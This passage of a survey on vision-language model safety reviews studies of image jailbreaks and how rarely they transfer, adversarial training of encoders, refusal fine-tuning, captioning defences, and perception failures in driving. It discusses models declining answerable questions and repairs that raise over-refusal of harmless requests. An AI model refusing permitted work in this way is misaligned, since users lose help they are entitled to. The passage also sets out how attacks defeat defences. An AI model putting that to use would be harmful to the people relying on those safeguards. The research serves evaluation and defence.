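In the resistant images, the false signal lost its advantage around layers 15 to 18 of the backbone's 28 layers. Arokiaraj and colleagues attribute this to the language model's expectations about what pictures contain. The same expectations lead a model to call a green banana yellow. They protect the answer when damaged features suggest something implausible, but harm it when the image really does show something implausible.

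The protection varied by object category. The attack worked on 50% to 67% of the trucks and trains but on no birds or beds. Each percentage rests on only a handful of images, because the 200 photographs were spread over COCO's 80 object categories. Simple image statistics didn't explain the pattern. The texture of the main object, which had helped predict attacks on older image classifiers, had a correlation of only −0.05 with how well the attack on the encoder succeeded.

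This is evidence that damaged features don't automatically lead to wrong answers, but it doesn't directly concern alignment. Rejecting a coconut as implausible doesn't make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request.

### Caution that doesn't track uncertainty

Ideally, a model that can't see clearly would become more careful, which would be the opposite of a compound effect. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied how caution relates to perception in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision. They asked the models 2,000 harmless questions from each of three benchmarks, once normally and once with an instruction to answer only if the evidence was clearly visible.

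The cautious instruction made the models decline many questions they would otherwise have answered. Qwen3-VL's abstention rate rose from zero to 32% on VQAv2, 28% on GQA and 56% on POPE. LLaVA's rate changed much less, reaching at most 13%. In one example, Qwen3-VL normally answered that a fork was in the picture, but with the instruction it replied "Not visible."

Gupta and Chakraborty then compared the questions the models answered under the cautious instruction with those they declined. They looked at two measures of uncertainty. One was the gap between the two likeliest next words, and the other was the entropy of the whole distribution:

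H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of word v, and H is high when the model spreads its probability over many words. Both measures were similar in the two groups. The models were therefore not simply declining the questions they were least sure about, which makes it less likely that caution will make up for poor perception.

#### Do the models still see the answer?

The main claim in *When Safety Overrides Vision* is that the visual evidence survives inside the model when it abstains. To test this, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred each image heavily and measured how much the score z of the answer's first word changed at each layer l:

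Vₗ = zₗ(clean image) − zₗ(blurred image)

They report that this difference persisted when the models abstained. But when a model abstains, its first word is part of the refusal, so the measure shows that the image affects the refusal, not that the model still holds the correct answer. The text also conflicts with two figure captions, which describe the image's influence as weakening in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA.

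A second experiment tests the claim more directly. Gupta and Chakraborty took the average difference between the internal states for abstentions and those for answers, and subtracted it while the model was responding. For Qwen3-VL under the cautious instruction, the results were:

| Benchmark | Correct | Abstained | Incorrect | Correct, after | Abstained, after | Incorrect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
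| VQAv2 | 63% | 32% | 5% | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| GQA | 53% | 28% | 19% | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| POPE | 41% | 56% | 3% | 68% | 1% | 33% |

On VQAv2, about 78% of the additional answers were correct, which supports the claim. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions, about 47% were correct, no better than guessing. Either the model didn't have the evidence in those cases, or the intervention damaged its ability to use it. Phi-3-Vision did much better on POPE. Its correct answers rose from 55% to 85%, and its errors fell.

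The experiment shows that caution reduces the models' use of perception, but a compound vulnerability requires the opposite direction, with damaged perception reducing safety. The "safety" here is also an added instruction about harmless questions rather than a trained refusal of harmful ones. Gupta and Chakraborty used blur only to measure how much a response depended on the image. Reporting how often the models abstained on the blurred images would have brought the study closer to testing for a compound vulnerability.

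### Base and aligned models under corruption

In a small 2026 workshop study, *Do Safety-Aligned Vision-Language Models Degrade Differently Under Common Image Corruptions?*, Mireku, Attah-Anyen and colleagues used images with noise, blur, altered brightness or JPEG compression to compare models before and after alignment training. They divided the aligned model's corruption error by that of its base version, so a ratio below 1 means the aligned model made fewer errors on corrupted images. Averaged over four benchmarks, the ratio was 1.10 for InternVL2.5-2B, 0.64 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B.

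These differences are too uncertain to support a conclusion. The study used 50 questions per benchmark for InternVL2.5 and 10 for the other models, so a single question changed Qwen2-VL's accuracy by ten percentage points. The InternVL2.5 tests may not all have used 50 questions either, since all 24 accuracies in the breakdown by severity are multiples of 10%, which would be very unlikely with 50 questions each. In that breakdown, the base model also scored higher with severe blur (50%) than with mild blur (20%).

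The comparisons have other problems too. The base version of Gemma had never learned to answer questions in the required format, and it scored 2% on clean images in a text-reading test, compared with 62% for the aligned version. Mireku and colleagues acknowledge that most of this gap reflects the ability to follow instructions. The Qwen2-VL comparison has a similar problem. The aligned version made 54% as many errors as the base version on damaged GQA images, but 29% as many on clean ones, so damage narrowed its lead.

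An extended test of Qwen2-VL with 11 corruptions gave a ratio of 6.96 on GQA, which would mean the aligned version is far worse than the base model. Mireku and colleagues say the ratio is high because the base model's near-zero accuracy on some corruptions made the denominator small. But low accuracy means a high error rate, which would make the denominator large, so the figure is probably a calculation error.

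InternVL2.5 offers the fairest comparison because its two versions share the same instruction training and differ only in that one was later aligned by training on preferred and rejected answers. The aligned version did better on damaged GQA images (0.83) and worse on MMBench (1.42). All of these tests measure accuracy, and Mireku and colleagues describe whether corruption erodes safety as still "entirely open".

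### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

If an optimised image gets past a model's refusals by exploiting a weakness in the encoder, it should also work on other models with the same encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on more than 40 VLMs, 18 of which they built for the test. The models combined several encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP, with language models from the Vicuna, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored how far each answer was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

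Every attack succeeded against the model its image was optimised against, and the same image worked for many different harmful requests. Safety training in the language model made no clear difference to how quickly the attack succeeded. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

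Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases. They built models with the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same initial projector, and varied only the later training:

| Difference from the attacked model | Result of the transferred image |
|---|---|
| Additional training data | Harmfulness score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Three passes through the same data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
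| Projector trained alone first | No transfer |

The score on the attacked model itself was about 87.5%. Computing the image with eight closely related models raised the transferred score almost to the maximum for most targets, but the image still failed on targets whose projector had a separate first stage of training.

That exception suggests that the projector matters. The separate first stage changes only the projector, so joint training then starts from a different projector. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model is critical to whether an attack transfers. This is a reasonable inference from one training variant, though the language model's weights must also have ended up different because it adapted to a different projector.

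#### What a shared encoder passes on

These results show that, at least for this kind of jailbreak, models do not inherit the weakness from the vision encoder alone. Training left the encoders unchanged, so if the attack depended only on the features of the attacked image, it should have worked on every model with the same encoder. It must also depend on how a particular projector and language model respond to those features.

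Images that cause false descriptions transfer between models more readily than jailbreak images, as those that Zhao and colleagues computed on public encoders showed. This is probably because they imitate the features of a real picture. If an image imitates the features of a lamp, every model built on CLIP has learned to associate those features with a lamp, whatever its projector. A jailbreak image has no such shared meaning to imitate, so the optimisation can settle on features that happen to affect one model's refusals but have no particular meaning in another model.

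Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a related reason: an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, while a 512-by-512-pixel image has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. So many of these images would work on the attacked model that the search is unlikely to find one that also works on other models. This would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

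Models do seem to inherit a general susceptibility to optimised images, since every model in the study had it, but not a weakness to the same image. An image tried on a model it had not been optimised against made that model's answers little or no more harmful. Altering the encoder's features was therefore not enough to weaken refusals unless the change suited the rest of the model. Random noise did make answers more toxic in experiments by Wang and colleagues, but a toxic continuation is much easier to produce than a harmful answer that someone could use.

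Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transfer is impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They note that Niu and colleagues (2024) reported jailbreak images that transferred to other open models, though that study differed from theirs in important ways.

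## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

A developer can repair a VLM by changing its encoder, projector or language backbone, or by giving the backbone a text description in place of the image. These repairs protect against different things. A better encoder helps against images computed to mislead the model, but a model that already answered harmful requests will mostly keep answering them. Refusal training reduces those answers, though it usually makes the model refuse more harmless questions as well.

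### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard repair for image classifiers. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that harms the network most, then adjusts the weights so that the network copes with the changed image:

minimise the average of [ max loss(x + δ) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The search inside the brackets is itself a white-box attack, so this training takes much more computation than the ordinary kind.

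*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to encoders that are already part of a VLM. An earlier method, TeCoA, had trained CLIP to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the right class names, which distorted the features of anything outside ImageNet's classes. TeCoA also trained only the direction of each feature vector, so the length could drift. This matters because LLaVA's projector uses both direction and length.

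Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs no class names. It starts from a copy E′ of the original encoder E and trains the copy to minimise

L(x) = max ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖² over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The target E(x) is the original encoder's output for the clean image. The budget includes a change of zero, so a small L also means that the new encoder's features for clean images are close to the original's. The projector then receives nearly the same features it was trained on, whether or not someone has altered the image. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into a finished LLaVA without retraining anything else. Training the new encoder took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

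These results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with attacks computed separately against each version of the model. COCO captions are scored with CIDEr, and TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs.

| Encoder (training budget) | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
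| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 9.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

FARE greatly improves on the original encoder, which fails completely under attack, but captions of attacked images still keep only about 40% of their clean score. FARE does much better against an attacker who wants one particular output. In 150 attempts to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence at 4/255, all succeeded with the original encoder and none with the stronger version of FARE. This fits the earlier finding that it is easier to change a model's answer than to make it give a specific one.

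The drawback is weaker ordinary vision, with the largest loss in reading text. The stronger FARE encoder also made LLaVA report nonexistent objects more often. Its F1 score on POPE, which penalizes both missed and invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

The study also provides evidence that attacks can transfer between models that share an encoder. Adversarial images computed against OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. Both models use CLIP, but they have different language backbones and connect them to the encoder differently. With the FARE encoder in LLaVA, the same images did almost no harm.

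#### Jailbreak images and a robust encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues then computed jailbreak images against LLaVA with each encoder and paired them with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many received a harmful answer:

| Size of image change | Original CLIP | FARE (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

Only the encoder differed between the two columns, so its weakness must be part of why these jailbreaks work. At 32/255, eight times the perturbation limit used in training, the attack added 16 harmful answers with the original encoder and 3 with FARE. But with either encoder, the model also gave about a dozen harmful answers to unaltered images, which a robust encoder can't prevent because there is no perturbation to resist. Schlarmann and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that a better jailbreak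 attack might do more damage.

### Robust training on a larger scale

FARE changes CLIP only slightly, to keep it compatible with existing models. *Robust-LLaVA* instead starts from encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image data and then on ImageNet, and trains a new LLaVA around each one so that the projector and language model can adapt to its features. The larger encoder, ViT-G, has a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for CLIP.

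| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Robust ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

ViT-G more than doubles FARE's caption score under attack but loses a further seven points on clean images. The encoders differ in size, training data and how much the rest of the model adapted, so the table doesn't show which of these mattered most. With ViT-G, the model also loses almost half of its clean TextVQA score, which would rule it out for reading receipts, forms or road signs.

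That loss also makes the jailbreak results harder to interpret. On HADES, where pictures carry part of the harmful content as lettering, the attack success rate fell from 62.4% with CLIP to 48.1% with ViT-G. Some of this drop may be real protection, but a model that reads poorly will also miss harmful words in a picture, which would lower the success rate too. The evidence of protection is better for optimised images, where the attack doesn't depend on reading. At a budget of 128/255, the number of toxic answers to 1,200 prompts fell from 503 with CLIP to 137 with ViT-G. With ViT-H, a somewhat smaller encoder trained in the same way, it fell only to 272, so the size of the benefit is hard to predict.

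#### Robust to attacks, fragile in fog

Adversarial training can make a model worse at coping with ordinary image damage. *Robust-LLaVA* measured how much of the caption score each model lost between the mildest and the most severe level of 15 corruptions. Six of them show the range:

| Corruption | Original CLIP | FARE (4/255) | Robust ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 56.7% |
| Low contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
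| Snow | 13.6% | 50.2% | 25.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 27.9% |
| Glass blur | 58.9% | 70.1% | 48.6% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 2.2% |

FARE lost more than ordinary CLIP on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and ViT-G did on 10. The paper describes its models as more resilient to common corruptions, which is true compared with FARE but mostly not compared with CLIP. These percentages exclude whatever each model lost between the clean image and the mildest level of corruption.

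A plausible reason is that adversarial training prepares the encoder for small changes scattered across the pixels, which noise resembles. Fog and low contrast shift large areas of the image in the same direction, by far more than the changes used in training. This repair could therefore do more harm than good for a car's camera, which will encounter fog far more often than an attack.

#### Two encoders are as weak as the weaker one

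*Robust-LLaVA* paired CLIP with a robust encoder, ViT-G, to add robustness while keeping CLIP's accuracy, and gave each encoder its own projector. On clean images the combined model scored 125.9, about the same as CLIP alone. Under a fairly quick attack at 4/255 it scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 for ViT-G alone and 12.4 for CLIP alone. The attacker needs to corrupt only one set of visual tokens, and the backbone has no way to identify the corrupted set.

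In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) extended adversarial training further into the VLM. They trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on attacked images from a web-scale dataset, then also used attacked images in visual instruction tuning. They report about 30% more robustness in captioning and 20% more in visual question answering than earlier defences. Those baselines were already robust models, so the gains don't show how much clean accuracy is lost compared with an ordinary LLaVA.

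### Teaching the language model to refuse

The usual repair on the language side is to fine-tune the model on a mix of harmful requests answered with refusals and harmless requests answered helpfully. VLGuard (Zong et al., 2024) does this with images. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) summarizes Zong and colleagues as finding that visual instruction tuning weakens the safety a language model starts with, and that fine-tuning on a small, inexpensive dataset restores it.

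The drawbacks of VLGuard, the fine-tuning recipe from Zong and colleagues' *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, depend on the model. In the comparison with Robust-VLGuard, the recipe made InternVL2 less toxic but sharply lowered its MM-Vet score, and it made MiniGPT-4 more toxic. The lower MM-Vet score could mean that InternVL2 became less capable or that it started refusing ordinary questions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

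Every repair of this kind should also be judged by its effect on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score exceeds 2. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A repair could lower the threshold to 1, or it could teach the model to recognise harm better, which might raise the average score of harmful requests to 3. Both changes would make the model refuse more harmful requests, but lowering the threshold would also increase over-refusal.

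| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 50% | 2% |
| Lower threshold | 84% | 16% |
| Better recognition | 84% | 2% |

The two repairs would score equally well on a benchmark of harmful requests. Only a test with harmless requests shows that one of the repairs makes the model seven times as likely to refuse an innocent user. Those harmless requests should be difficult, since even an overcautious model will usually agree to describe a photograph of a dog.

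### A safety module beside the projector

*Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) places its repair between the encoder and the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It keeps the original projector and adds a "safety projector" that extracts signs of risk from the same encoder features. It also adds a few trainable safety tokens alongside the visual tokens. A classifier called the safety head combines this information with the user's text to estimate the type and level of risk. When it detects a risk, the system adds a corresponding instruction to the language model's input.

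Liu and colleagues first trained these modules alone, on about 14,000 examples, with the encoder and language model frozen. They then froze the modules and fine-tuned the language model on about 100,000 examples, most of them harmless. The whole process took about nine hours on one machine.

On RTVLM, a set of tests for misleading, private, unsafe and unfair content, GPT-4's average rating of the answers rose from 6.39 to 8.26 out of 10. This result needs some discounting because the researchers trained on 80% of RTVLM and tested on the rest, so the test questions closely resembled the training data. A version without the safety head or safety tokens still reached 7.59, so about two thirds of the gain came from something else, probably the fine-tuning.

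The safety head made a much clearer difference with pornographic images, a category RTVLM doesn't cover. Adding the head raised the rating from 1.51 to 7.64. Across four test sets, it identified the risk level correctly for an average of 96% of the images. The features that reach an ordinary projector evidently contain enough information to recognise such images, even when LLaVA doesn't act on it.

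The language side improved less. Liu and colleagues tested it with text attacks and with XSTest, which also has a harmful half:

| Share of requests answered | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With safety modules |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Harmful, with a text attack on the opening words | 78.3% | 69.9% |
| XSTest, harmful | 26.5% | 7.0% |
| XSTest, harmless | 91.2% | 78.1% |

The model still complied with most requests that came with a simple text attack, and the share of harmless questions it answered fell by 13 percentage points. The repair seems to have lowered the threshold for refusing as well as improving recognition. General ability hardly suffered. MMBench rose from 64.3 to 68.5, probably because of the extra training data, while the perception score on MME, a yes-or-no test, fell by about 2%.

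The safety head depends on the same frozen encoder as the rest of the model, so an image that shifts the encoder's features could also cause the safety head to miss a risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective against sophisticated adversarial attacks.

### Describing the image in words first

If a language model refuses harmful requests in text but not when they come with an image, one remedy is to turn the image into text. ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), which Gou and colleagues published in 2024, lets the VLM answer normally and then checks the answer for harm. If the check flags the answer, ECSO converts the image into a caption and generates a new answer from text alone, so the language model receives the request in the form it learned to refuse.

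*Two Birds, One Projection* (Han, Seol and colleagues, 2026) compared ECSO with other defences on LLaVA-1.6-7B. MLLM-Protector adds a trained harm detector to the model, and Immune uses a reward model to guide word choice as the model writes the answer.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | HADES, attack success | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 39.1% | 41.9 | 57.2 | 1,715 |
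| ECSO | 8.5% | 12.0% | 41.3 | 54.2 | 1,602 |
| MLLM-Protector | 7.5% | 16.1% | 37.2 | 48.1 | 725 |
| Immune | 9.4% | 14.5% | 21.2 | 41.3 | 1,395 |

On MM-SafetyBench the three defences are within two points of each other, but they reduce general performance by very different amounts. MLLM-Protector cuts the MME score by more than half, and Immune cuts the MM-Vet score by about half. Han and colleagues ran this comparison to promote their own method, which edits hidden states, so they had no particular reason to tune the competitors well. Even so, ECSO's losses are moderate. On the 13B version of LLaVA, its loss on ScienceQA was larger, at nearly six points.

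ECSO discards the image only after its check flags an answer, so the losses on ordinary questions suggest that the check sometimes flags harmless answers. ECSO then replaces the image with a caption of a sentence or two, which can't preserve the details of a diagram. Flagged requests also take longer because the model has to answer, check its answer, describe the image and answer again.

ECSO can't make the model safer than its backbone is on text alone. If visual training has weakened text-only refusals, as it did in Llama-2 Chat, captioning the image won't restore them. Wording that disguises a request's intent can also defeat the method. When Han and colleagues combined this kind of text attack with requests written in the image, ECSO lowered the attack success rate only from 27.2% to 16.8%.

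Captioning restores the model's ability to refuse harmful content that it recognizes in an image, but it does not correct recognition errors. The VLM writes the caption using the same encoder, so if an attack makes it mistake a photograph of a tank for an ambulance, the caption will mention an ambulance.

### Do both pathways need repair?

The repair method CARE (Causal Analysis and Repair for Enhancing Safety) offers some evidence, because its inventors tested its visual and textual parts separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) first disabled parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision to find which ones safety depends on. Disabling the middle layers of the backbone had the largest effects, and disabling the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, had more effect than disabling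 attention.

CARE then collects the internal states of these blocks for successful attacks and for harmless inputs. It looks for directions u in which the attack states vary much more than the harmless ones:

C_m u = λ C_b u

C_m and C_b are the covariance matrices for the malicious and benign inputs, and λ is the malicious variance along u divided by the benign variance. The method removes the 256 directions with the largest λ from the model's state while it answers, then adds back some of a typical harmless state. It does this once with directions from the most relevant visual tokens and once with directions from text tokens, and takes a weighted average of the two results.

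For Qwen2.5-VL, the attack success rates were:

| Version | JailbreakV (benchmark) | MM-SafetyBench | Toxicity image, 64/255 | Jailbreak image, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.0% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 73.2% |
| Random directions | 22.3% | 36.1% | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| Text part only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 46.1% | 30.2% |
| Visual part only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Both parts | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% |

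Removing the visual part raised the attack success rate of the toxicity images from 4.60% to 46.13%. Removing the text part raised the rate on JailbreakV, where many attacks rely on the wording, from 6.55% to 14.3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the visual part is crucial against image attacks and the text part against harmful language.

The two parts' roles are less distinct than that. Removing either part weakened the defence by about the same amount against the optimised jailbreak images. The text part alone did better on JailbreakV than the visual part alone, but only by 3.6 points. The table does show that both parts help against every attack and that neither is enough alone. Using random directions didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

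Both parts of CARE act inside the language backbone, and neither changes the encoder or the projector, so this result doesn't show that the encoder and the language model both need repair. "Visual" refers to the tokens from which the method learned its directions. The version with both parts also uses twice as many directions as either part alone. Testing a version with 512 directions from text tokens would show whether the second kind of token matters or only the number of directions.

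JailbreakV attacks succeed against undefended LLaVA-OneVision 45.7% of the time in the main results but 22.0% in the ablation, so the Qwen figures are safer to use. The published proof that CARE suppresses malicious variation can't be right. It bounds a squared length by (1 − λ) times another squared length, but λ exceeds 1 for the directions CARE selects, which would make the bound negative, and a squared length can't be negative. The error removes the guarantee but doesn't affect the measured results.

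CARE lowered Qwen's MM-Vet score by 5.7% and its MMBench score by about 1%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, refusals rose from 15.1% to 21.9%. Estimating the directions from more varied harmless images recovered some of the MM-Vet loss.

A better test of whether the encoder and the language model both need repair would compare models with a robust encoder, a repaired language model, both, and neither. The closest result so far comes from the experiment with SimCLIP and ReGap, where a robust encoder and a retrained projector together reduced unsafe answers by more than the sum of their separate effects.

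### What a safety score can hide

Some requests are harmful only when the image and text are combined. A user might ask where to warm their hands quickly and attach a photograph of an open fire. The SIUO benchmark consists of such pairs. Pragma-VL, a recent system for handling them, uses a data set of about 123,000 items and several training stages, including reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

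Lee and colleagues tested whether a high score on SIUO requires that much work. They chose 700 ordinary photographs and had a larger VLM write two requests for each, one harmless and one that becomes harmful only with the image. They paired each request with a suitable answer, which gave 1,400 examples for simple fine-tuning. They measured over-refusal on the harmless questions in VLGuard.

| Model | Training | Safe answers on SIUO | Harmless questions refused |
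|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None added | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,400 examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL, two versions | 59.9–61.1% | 41.0–42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,400 examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL, two versions | 64.3–68.9% | 23.4–25.0% |

The small data set produced higher safety scores and far fewer unnecessary refusals. Out of 1,000 harmless questions like these, Qwen would refuse about 70 after the simple training and more than 400 after Pragma-VL's. A program counted refusals by keyword, so it might have included some answers that only gave a warning, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

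Lee and colleagues designed their examples for exactly the kind of harm that SIUO tests, while Pragma-VL's training data cover much more, so the comparison doesn't prove that simple fine-tuning is better overall. Lee and colleagues conclude that very different amounts of safety training can produce similar scores, so the score doesn't measure how firmly a model has learned to be safe.

They also searched the trained Qwen model's internal states for signs that it recognises these combinations, using nine standard methods to look for a direction that separates harmful pairs from harmless ones. The best reached an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful pair scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. When they removed that direction, the model either went on refusing or stopped producing coherent text, which suggests that its refusals don't depend on it.

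A model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply with it. A repair that only improves recognition may therefore not change the model's behaviour, and a probe that detects harm almost perfectly isn't evidence that the model will refuse. The safety modules for LLaVA address this by turning the safety head's output into an explicit instruction, which may be why the head helped more than the safety tokens did.

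### Why a defence needs attacks designed against it

A defence can pass a test because no harmful image change exists within the budget, or because the search failed to find one. Which explanation is more likely depends on how the tester computes the attack. If f is the original model and D is a defence applied to the image x, a weak test finds the change δ that does most harm to f(x + δ), then submits the same altered image to the defended model. A proper test searches for the change that does most harm to f(D(x + δ)). When the defence changes the model's weights, as FARE does, a proper test attacks the model with its new weights.

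Schlarmann and colleagues found that the results of these tests can differ widely. LLaVA with the FARE encoder scored 105.3 on adversarial images computed against the original LLaVA, about the same as on clean images, so this test alone would have made the defence look nearly perfect. On images computed against the FARE version itself, with the same budget of 4/255, it scored 40.9.

Measured robustness also depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the FARE model scored 61.1 under a quick attack at 4/255 and 35.1 under a more thorough one. Some defences provide almost no benefit under stronger attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had found that changing the text prompt, for example by warning the model that the image might be manipulated, made an ordinary LLaVA much more robust. When *Robust-LLaVA* tested this with stronger attacks, the warning raised the caption score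 only from 3.0 to 5.0, compared with 126.5 on clean images.

A proper test of refusals also has to let the attacker change the wording, since a user who wants a harmful answer controls both the text and the picture. The safety modules and ECSO both looked much weaker when the request itself was part of the attack.

Fu and colleagues tested CARE with images from three different attack algorithms, and it held up against all of them. But they don't say whether any of the attacks took CARE into account. If none did, the attacks' 4.6% success rate is comparable to FARE's score of 105.3 rather than its score of 40.9, and an attacker who knew about CARE might do considerably better.

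## What can go wrong when such a model drives, diagnoses or operates a computer?

When a VLM only answers questions, its mistakes do harm if someone acts on them. A VLM that steers a car or clicks buttons acts on its own mistakes. There are three main routes to harm, and they start with different failures:

| Route to harm | What usually fails first | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a scene, with no attacker involved | The vision encoder, or the backbone's use of what the encoder supplied | Patients, passengers, people nearby |
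| A user seeks help that the model should refuse | The language backbone's refusals | Usually someone other than the user |
| A third party plants an image that the system will process | The encoder, if the image contains a computed pattern; the backbone, if it contains written instructions | The user, or people near the machine |

A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about another. Refusal training, for example, won't help a car detect a cyclist.

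The driving and robot results below come mainly from simulations, and the medical results come from laboratory tests in which researchers give a model prepared images. None involves a system failing in real use, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

### Driving

In some experimental driving systems, a VLM recommends an action such as "slow down" to separate driving software. In others, the VLM plans the car's path, and no separate planner can override it. A model that runs on the car's computer also has to be small.

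Theodoridis and colleagues rendered their matched traffic scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, with objects 5 to 50 metres away. They used the scenes to test five VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two training versions. They compared each model's one-word answer with that of a linear probe trained on the model's final internal state. The percentages of correct answers with the object 5 metres away are given below; guessing would score 50%.

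| Model | Truck's blinker: model | Truck's blinker: probe | Bicycle's direction: model | Bicycle's direction: probe | Pedestrian's direction: model | Pedestrian's direction: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 50.0 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| VST-3B, supervised training | 58.0 | 98.1 | 49.0 | 85.5 | 50.0 | 62.6 |
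| VST-3B, plus reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 99.7 | 38.0 | 87.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50.0 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 66.6 |

The blinker question is the clearest case of visual information that is present but unused. InternVL3.5's answers were right half the time, which is what it would score by giving the same answer to every image. Yet the probe identified which blinker was on almost without error. In all the models, this information became easy to read only in the middle layers of the backbone. InternVL3.5's backbone therefore seems to have extracted the answer and then failed to turn it into the right word, which a better encoder would probably not fix.

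When asked which way a pedestrian 5 metres ahead was walking, no model did clearly better than guessing. The probe also did little better than guessing, so most of the information was missing by the final layer. The encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL kept some of it in the spatial arrangement of their features, but their backbones lost it. InternVL3.5 lost much of it in the projector. DriveFusionQA's extra training on driving scenes did not help.

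At a distance, the model is limited mainly by its encoder. The probes detected a pedestrian's presence almost perfectly up to about 20 metres and less well from 30 metres. At 30 metres, the pedestrian fills a box of 49 by 92 pixels, about 0.2% of the simulated camera image. A car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds.

#### Why a model might not use what it has

The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 800 labelled images for the exact question it had to answer, while the VLM had to answer without such training. A high probe score shows that the information was available, but not that the model had learned to use it.

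Part of the gap may arise because the model splits its probability among words with the same meaning. For example, a model might give a probability of 30% to "none", 25% to "zero" and 35% to "one". It then puts 55% on there being no pedestrians, but answers "one" because that is the most likely single word. Theodoridis and colleagues found signs of this. In many cases, a simple classifier could close most of the gap by using the probabilities of several words with similar meanings. In others it couldn't, so split probabilities are only a partial explanation.

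Theodoridis and colleagues also tested whether the probes had found information that affects the output. They shifted the models' internal states along a probe's direction and asked for a description of the scene. This removed a pedestrian from the description in at least 94% of valid cases for every model. Changing the number of pedestrians worked in 47 of 48 cases for the supervised version of VST-3B but only 3 of 38 for DriveFusionQA, although the two models have the same types of encoder and backbone. The driving-specific training may have weakened the link between DriveFusionQA's internal representations and its output. The researchers caution that they didn't search for the best way to shift each model's states.

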